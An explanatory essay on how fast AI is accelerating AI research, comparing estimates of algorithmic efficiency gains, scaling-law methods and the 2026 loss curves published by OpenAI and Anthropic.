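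Results have improved too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that its agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents, rather than from greater ability. In OpenAI's earlier analysis, another AI system estimated the difficulty and outcome of the tasks.

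The agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

To estimate how much time such success rates might save, suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task themselves if the attempt failed.

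| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.12 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.13 hours | 2.7 |

The real saving can be larger, because a researcher can often fix a failed attempt with a short instruction. From early 2026 to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The real saving can also be smaller if mistakes are hard to find.

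Agents have taken over work that used to interrupt people. OpenAI's researchers post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. People still do most of the planning, and agents devote only a tiny fraction of their output to it. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

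### Faster tasks and faster progress

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how a large improvement in one task can produce only a small one overall. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It made an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training software 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

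The 23% kernel speedup and the 1% cut in training time are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by 19%, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even a 1% cut saves a lot of money on a very large training run. AlphaEvolve also did in days what had taken engineers months, but this labour saving did not make model development as a whole many times faster.

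Research has the same structure. One round of an experiment might take two days to program, five to run and one to analyse. If agents cut the programming and analysis from three days to one, the round takes six days instead of eight and is only a third faster. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but only if they have enough chips. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of compute had also grown greatly.

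Epoch AI looked for effects of AI in the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Contributors merged work that Epoch AI classed as very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. The increase suggests people can now finish large pieces of programming more often, though changes in the team or the product could explain some of it. The data also cover only software engineering, and better software does not necessarily lead to better models.

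Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. These figures don't mean that Anthropic's models improve four or eight times as fast, because some of the extra code is less valuable and some of the work of developing models isn't programming.

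A survey question at OpenAI may give a better idea of the overall benefit. To keep the best coding agents, the median respondent would accept a 30% cut in their team's compute or a 40% cut in its staff. If a team's progress were proportional to its compute, the first answer would imply that agents make progress about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). The same reasoning for staff gives about 1.7 times (1/0.6). The implied benefit would be smaller with diminishing returns to either resource. The question was hypothetical, but the respondents use the agents every day and compete for compute.

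Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that AI research from end to end is not accelerating significantly, though some components are becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and greater investment in the organisation.

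Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. AI may have become more useful in the meantime, or he may have been talking about the components Google had already described as partly automated. The October report is stronger evidence because it compares progress with an earlier trend and considers other explanations.

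The same kind of comparison at Anthropic gives the opposite result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress there has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026).

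Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remain uncertain what it shows overall.

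## How fast efficiency improves overall

The savings from better data, model design and post-training overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. To get an overall rate, researchers compare whole models to see how much less training compute the newer ones need for the same performance. Their estimates range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because the researchers measure different things.

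### The least compute that reaches a score

One way to measure efficiency gains is to hold capability fixed. The researcher picks a benchmark score, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to those models' compute over time on a logarithmic plot. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress.

Two models are enough for a rough version. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months works out to

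10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40

or 40-fold a year. An equally good model would have needed even less compute. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

The method can give absurd results when two models come out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that the difference reflects real progress in software. xAI may just have used more compute than it needed.

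The estimated rate also depends on the target score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied the method to image recognition and found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, a reduction of about 3-fold a year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000-fold a year.

### A formula with a date in it

The other method fits one formula to all the models, with terms for compute, performance and time. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. They credit better technology with any growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

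Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the first large estimate for language models. They started from DeepMind's formula for the loss and let both of its penalties shrink over time:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor on the loss. Y is the year a model came out and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants g and h are the rates at which better methods reduce the penalties for too few parameters and too little text.

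A year of progress reduces the second penalty as much as multiplying the data by e^(h/β) would. The data a model needs therefore halves every (β/h)·ln 2 years, and by the same reasoning the parameters it needs halve every (α/g)·ln 2 years. If α and β are both 0.05, g is 0.0175 and h is 0.035, the parameters needed halve every two years and the data every year. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the rates add up to 1.5 halvings of compute a year, or one every eight months.

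Ho and colleagues collected data on more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests of 25 models. Of these, 231 had all the necessary information. The models dated from 2012 to 2023, and their loss was measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

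In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives nearly the same range, 2- to 6-fold. Extending the estimate over nine years gives the 22,000-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain, but no comparison in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

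The formula can't separate better algorithms from better text, and it covers only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score. They took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. This method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale. The researchers then related the score S to training compute C:

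S = k·ln(C) + q

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and q is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To separate the two, the researchers estimated k from models within the same family, trained with one recipe at different sizes. The average for three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score. Among the models that set new records, q rose by 0.297 a year. The increase in compute that would raise the score by the same amount is

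e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

so the compute needed for a given score fell about 6-fold a year.

This estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The rate is about 4-fold using k from the Llama 2 family alone, and about 20-fold using k from Llama 3.1, where compute seems to help less and better methods must therefore explain more of the progress. Including statistical error widens the range to 1- to 50-fold.

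Other measures of capability give similar results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimated efficiency gains of about 3.5-fold a year.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Suppose one company uses 1e26 FLOP to train the first model that reaches some level of capability, and a year later another company reaches the same level with 1e25. The compute needed to catch up has fallen tenfold. But the first company can make the same gain at the frontier, using 1e26 FLOP to train a model that would once have taken 1e27, only if the new methods work just as well at the larger scale.

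Followers also have advantages over leaders. They can train on the first model's outputs (distillation), copy published methods, and aim for a result they know is possible. If a follower relied on distillation, its method may be useless to a company with no better model to learn from.

Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because both of the models being compared exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well the old methods would have worked with more compute than anyone used with them.

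Scher measured catch-up from March 2023 to September 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher drew a separate line for every five points on the index. The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher considered more reliable fell 57-fold a year, which the paper's title rounds to 60.

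The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest, for a score of 45, starts with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Leaving out this line reduces the weighted average from 57-fold to 25-fold but barely changes the median, so the median is the better summary. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

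One reader thought the method unreliable and suspected that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold. The reader withdrew that objection and still thought the method overstated catch-up, but their forecasts for the following year were similar. Scher expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall 20-fold, and the reader expected about 13-fold.

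*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a larger study that separates catch-up from the frontier more clearly. It relates scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro to training compute, release period and developer for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, which were about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.4-fold a year.

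Catch-up was faster. The least compute any major developer used to reach a low score of 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Since the data cover only two and a half years, the yearly declines were at least 4.8-fold and 36-fold. Some of the gains came from methods that only certain companies had. By this measure, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently.

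At the frontier, compute mattered far more than shared methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. That would be enough to explain the whole rise in the top score, but the estimate is probably too high. Llama 2 70B used about 8e23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 4e27, eight times the figure that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs. If GPT-4.5 used the amount they give, compute grew about 600-fold, which is still much larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

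### Ho's tenfold guess

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence and guessed that software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess includes post-training, which most of the estimates cover only partly.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that efficiency improves 4.5-fold a year, to allow for reinforcement learning and other improvements that don't lower the loss. At the low end of the estimates, Gundlach found 1.6-fold a year in the NanoGPT speedrun, or about 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data.

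| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, 2019–2026 | 1.6, or 2.2 with better data | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.4 | Not given |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2–40 |
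| Redwood Research | Judgement, with post-training | 4.5 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Record-setting models on many benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho (2026) | Judgement, with post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Scher, median and weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 and 57 | Not given |
| Scher, judgement | Catch-up | 20 | 2–200 |

Some of these ranges are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements, so their widths aren't directly comparable. Ho also gives a much wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5- to 64-fold, based on updated data.

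Ho tested the guess against pairs of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but did far better on MMLU. With its older methods, OpenAI would have had to increase training compute by the equivalent of 2- to 5-fold a year to get the same improvement. The second pair, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient over that period, and Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in algorithms alone could have done this. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain part of it.

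For progress at the frontier, a 3- to 6-fold gain seems better supported than a 10-fold one. A 10-fold gain is more plausible for catching up to the frontier, where distillation and copying count as real savings.

### When better developers use more compute

The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could make the estimated rate too low or too high, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

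Suppose the developers with the best methods also train on the most data. Better methods and more data both lower their loss, but the formula attributes the whole improvement to data. This overstates the effect of data, so the estimated rate of progress over time is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can already beat their competitors without using more.

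Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when better methods went with less (−0.5). The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also roughly estimates the real error. A later reanalysis of DeepMind's experiments, which held the methods fixed, put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their collection of models. Since the rate of progress is h divided by this exponent, an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. The correction applies to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so a 2.7-fold gain would become about 1.1-fold.

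But the exponents are not directly comparable, because the 0.37 comes from a formula with a floor on the loss and the preferred version of Ho and colleagues' formula has no floor. Without a floor, the exponent has to be much smaller to fit the same curve. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the floor, and their controlled experiments gave an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Much of the ninefold difference is therefore probably unrelated to developers' choices.

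Mertens and colleagues provide a partial check, because their formula has a separate term for each major developer. Removing lasting differences between companies in this way still leaves progress of about 3.4-fold a year. They found weak signs that developers of larger models were less efficient, which would make the 2024 estimate too high, but this was not statistically significant. The check can't correct for differences within a company, which were large. After allowing for compute, developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

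### Missing compute and targeted tests

Published figures for training compute mostly cover pretraining, so they make newer models look more efficient than they are if those models also use a lot of reinforcement learning. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the pretraining compute, but its reinforcement learning takes as much compute as its pretraining, the real saving is 5-fold rather than 10-fold. Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most models in the data, which would make this error small. The error will grow as developers expand reinforcement learning.

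Distillation has a similar effect. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute, which looks like a gain of more than 30-fold if BERT's own training is excluded. This fairly measures the compute needed to catch up, but it exaggerates progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues tried to leave out distilled models for this reason, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

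Longer answers, which use more compute at inference, also make newer models look more efficient to train. One reader of Scher's article noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the index without extended thinking and 50 with it.

Errors in the data also raise the catch-up estimates. The method picks the model with the lowest compute, so an entry that understates a model's compute can set a record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of about 200-fold a year because of a few wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. Missing data can have the same effect. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including it would have made the steepest line less steep.

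Training aimed at the benchmarks raises the estimates too. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold gain from shared progress, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Scher's index includes recent tests of agents, which few developers were training for in 2023, so it puts older models at a disadvantage, though it is useful for estimating how little compute a developer needs to train a model for today's uses. Ho thinks that correcting for targeting should lower the estimates only slightly, since models also improve on tasks outside the benchmarks.

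The strongest reason to raise the estimates is that those based on loss miss most post-training improvements. No reliable yearly rate exists for these improvements. Anthropic has informally estimated 3-fold, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by the 2.7-fold rate for pretraining gives about 8-fold, close to Ho's guess, but the combined gain from different sources is usually smaller than the product.

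There is also some disagreement about what should count as algorithmic progress. Redwood Research would include better software for filtering data, but not data that a company buys or practice environments that many people build by hand. Such data and environments improve a model but can't be reduced to a few reusable ideas. Excluding them would lower the rate, though no study has measured by how much.

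### Two histories that look the same

Gains that grow with scale cause a further problem. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with an extreme alternative, T × min(A, T), in which better methods help only a developer with enough compute to use them.

If A and T both start at 1 and grow tenfold a year, both models give capabilities of 1, 100 and 10,000, so they would fit past data equally well. If compute then stopped growing, capability would keep rising tenfold a year in the first model but stop in the second.

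Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that comparing today's methods with those of ten years ago, at today's scale, counts much of the effect of growing compute as progress in algorithms. Comparing each method with the one it replaced a few months earlier avoids most of this error. Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare methods over these shorter intervals, so their internal estimates should be more reliable on this point than historical estimates that span many years.

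Whitfill prefers to run experiments that randomly assign methods or compute. Another option is to find events that changed how much compute developers had without changing the quality of their methods.

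## What the labs' own loss curves show

Outsiders who estimate software progress have to compare models from different companies, using uncertain compute figures and benchmarks that some developers may have trained for. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their own models over several years. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic's probably fell somewhat faster. Neither company gave the training compute for each model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from efficiency gains.

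### OpenAI's thirteen models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to compress text. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a token that the model gave probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits in a compressed file. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards.

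OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, writes in a summary of GPT-4.5's training that OpenAI chose its internal code because it deliberately keeps that code out of the training data. Questions from public benchmarks often end up in web text, so a model may have memorised the answers.

The table lists some of the results. The first two losses are rounded figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other numbers come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores use Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI.

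| OpenAI model | Year | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

At a loss of 0.99, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of 37%, and at a loss of 0.761, 47%. Code has strict rules and a lot of repetition, so it is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

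Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that further transformative abilities should appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### The bend in February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to Pachocki's range in about two and a half to four months, instead of the one and a half to two and a half years it would take at the old pace.

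The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss fell by only about 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, so the earlier line averages one large improvement with a long flat stretch.

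### From loss to effective compute

The scaling law L = E + A·C^(-a) can turn a fall in loss into a rise in effective compute. Subtracting the floor E from both losses and dividing one by the other removes the constant A, which leaves

C₂/C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the earlier and later losses, and C₂/C₁ is the growth in effective compute, measured relative to the old methods.

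OpenAI has not published E or a for its code sample, so the results below are only illustrations. With no floor and an exponent of 0.05, as in the 2020 scaling-law paper, the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 gives

(0.902 / 0.761)^20 ≈ 30

or a 30-fold increase in effective compute. Other values of the constants give very different answers.

| Assumed floor E | a = 0.05 | a = 0.10 | a = 0.15 |
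|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 210 | 14 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 5,600 | 75 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 290,000 | 540 | 66 |

The uncertainty is smaller than the whole table suggests, because a curve with a higher floor needs a larger exponent to fit the same training runs. The estimated increase depends mostly on how far ten times the compute would have lowered the loss from 0.902. With a floor of 0 and an exponent of 0.05, the loss would have fallen by 0.098. With 0.5 and 0.10 it would have fallen by 0.083, and with 0.6 and 0.15 by 0.088. These three pairs give fairly similar increases of 30-, 75- and 66-fold.

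The real effect of compute on this code could be much smaller, however. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. Suppose GPT-4.5 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-4o and its methods were no better. If each further tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would need five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times the compute. It is hard to believe that compute grew that much in about a year and a half. GPT-4.5's training run may have been unusually inefficient, or OpenAI's newer methods may gain more from scale, or its newer training data may look more like the test code.

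Applying the formula to the yearly rates, with a starting loss of 0.90, no floor and an exponent of 0.05, gives effective compute growth of about 1.6-fold a year before the bend and 45-fold a year after it. The first figure is lower than most estimates of software progress alone, even though effective compute also includes any growth in compute itself. One reason may be that OpenAI used better methods to save compute instead of lowering the loss.

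### Two years of research at once

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks that public information largely explains the bend. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years, which gw regards as common knowledge. Once it solved these problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that had been available for some time.

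gw infers that the pretrained model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, or a close relative, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That would place the model five to six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI seems to have had time for a full run, or for several overlapping runs of increasing size. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

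OpenAI's own numbers offer some support for the view that the company was catching up in 2026 rather than breaking with the long-run trend. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 improvement only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached in early 2025. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.15. That implies effective compute grew about 2.7-fold a year, assuming no floor and an exponent of 0.05, or about 3.4-fold a year, assuming a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.10. Under either set of assumptions, this is slower than the historical growth in training compute alone, which has been 4.1-fold a year for notable models.

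If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the old ideas and spare chips. If AI systems that help with research are the main cause, the fast pace should continue. The unreleased model's further drop of 0.029 by November took two to three months if OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra by early September, as gw's account implies. That is a rate of 0.12 to 0.17 a year, so there is no clear slowdown yet. But gw's account allows for several scale-ups in a row, and one more model isn't enough to decide between the explanations.

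### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. A small sample may cover few kinds of code, and models could improve on those more than on text in general.

Ord's more specific objection is that the test consists of code, which developers have emphasized more in training recent models. If a developer doubles the share of code in its training data and changes nothing else, the loss on code will probably fall, but the loss on history books may rise. Converting the drop in code loss into effective compute would then exaggerate the gain in efficiency. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code because a model's loss on one kind may not predict its loss on the others.

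Ivanov found in a study of open models that their capability scores keep rising at a fixed perplexity. To test how much the choice of text matters, he measured each model's loss on nine datasets, three each of web text, code and other material. The average losses for the three groups were strongly correlated, and he concludes that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much.

This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the whole bend, but doesn't rule that out. Ivanov's models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better, so the range of sizes alone would produce a strong correlation. Losses on individual datasets did not always agree as closely, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset. Ivanov also had no access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could answer the objection by publishing the same curve for prose.

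A change of tokeniser may have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-4o used a newer tokeniser than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If the newer tokeniser splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.81 with the old tokeniser, and the apparent lack of progress after GPT-4 would come from the switch. The difference for OpenAI's code is unknown. An uncorrected switch in 2024 could not by itself have caused a drop in 2026, but it could make the drop look more exceptional by hiding earlier progress.

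### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded on 4 December by publishing the losses of his company's models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also compares these losses with capability scores. The Chinese technology news site 机器之心 lists the main values.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
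|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
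| Claude Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but the companies used different test data, so the gap doesn't show that Claude predicts text better. Only the changes within each series are informative.

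According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's view that OpenAI had a backlog.

The estimate of how much Anthropic sped up depends heavily on whether the unreleased models are included. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by another 0.013. 机器之心 dates the launch of Fable 5.2 to September, which gives a rate of 0.031 a year. Anthropic announced the release on 9 November, which gives 0.022, barely faster than before. Replacing Fable 5.2 with the unreleased November model raises the rate to 0.043. But that comparison is uneven, because an unreleased model appears on the curve months earlier in its development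 than a released one, which appears only when customers can use it. The three unreleased models are easier to compare with one another. Their loss fell by 0.013 in three months, or 0.052 a year, which suggests a real acceleration but covers a very short period.

### Capability that loss does not measure

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit on AI development mainly because it misses the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. A limit set between their losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but 3.7 scores more than 10 points higher.

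The relation between loss and score is unstable among the newest Claude models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model, the loss fell six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the unreleased August model despite a higher loss. Post-training could explain these differences, though some are small enough to be partly noise.

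Kaplan also argues that developers could raise their reported loss at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test data in a format the model rarely saw. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives the right token a probability of zero, but it can be arbitrarily capable. Changes like the ones Kaplan describes could shift a loss curve for reasons unrelated to compute, even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

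His last objection is that a limit on loss would push developers to pretrain smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning. They could even move some ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where the reported figure would not include it.

### Why the capability scores did not bend

OpenAI's loss and its capability scores began improving faster at different times. The scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the loss was flat. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers started using more compute for each answer, doing more reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning. In 2026, the loss began to fall much faster, but the ECI and METR's capability index showed no matching change.

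Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text, which the loss measures, and in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A model that can check its work and try another approach gains more from a long answer than one that repeats its first mistake. Models can write at length on both capability indices, so using tokens better can raise their scores even if the loss barely changes. The balance between the two abilities has shifted over time at OpenAI. Faster progress in prediction may therefore have coincided with slower progress in using tokens, leaving the overall trend fairly straight.

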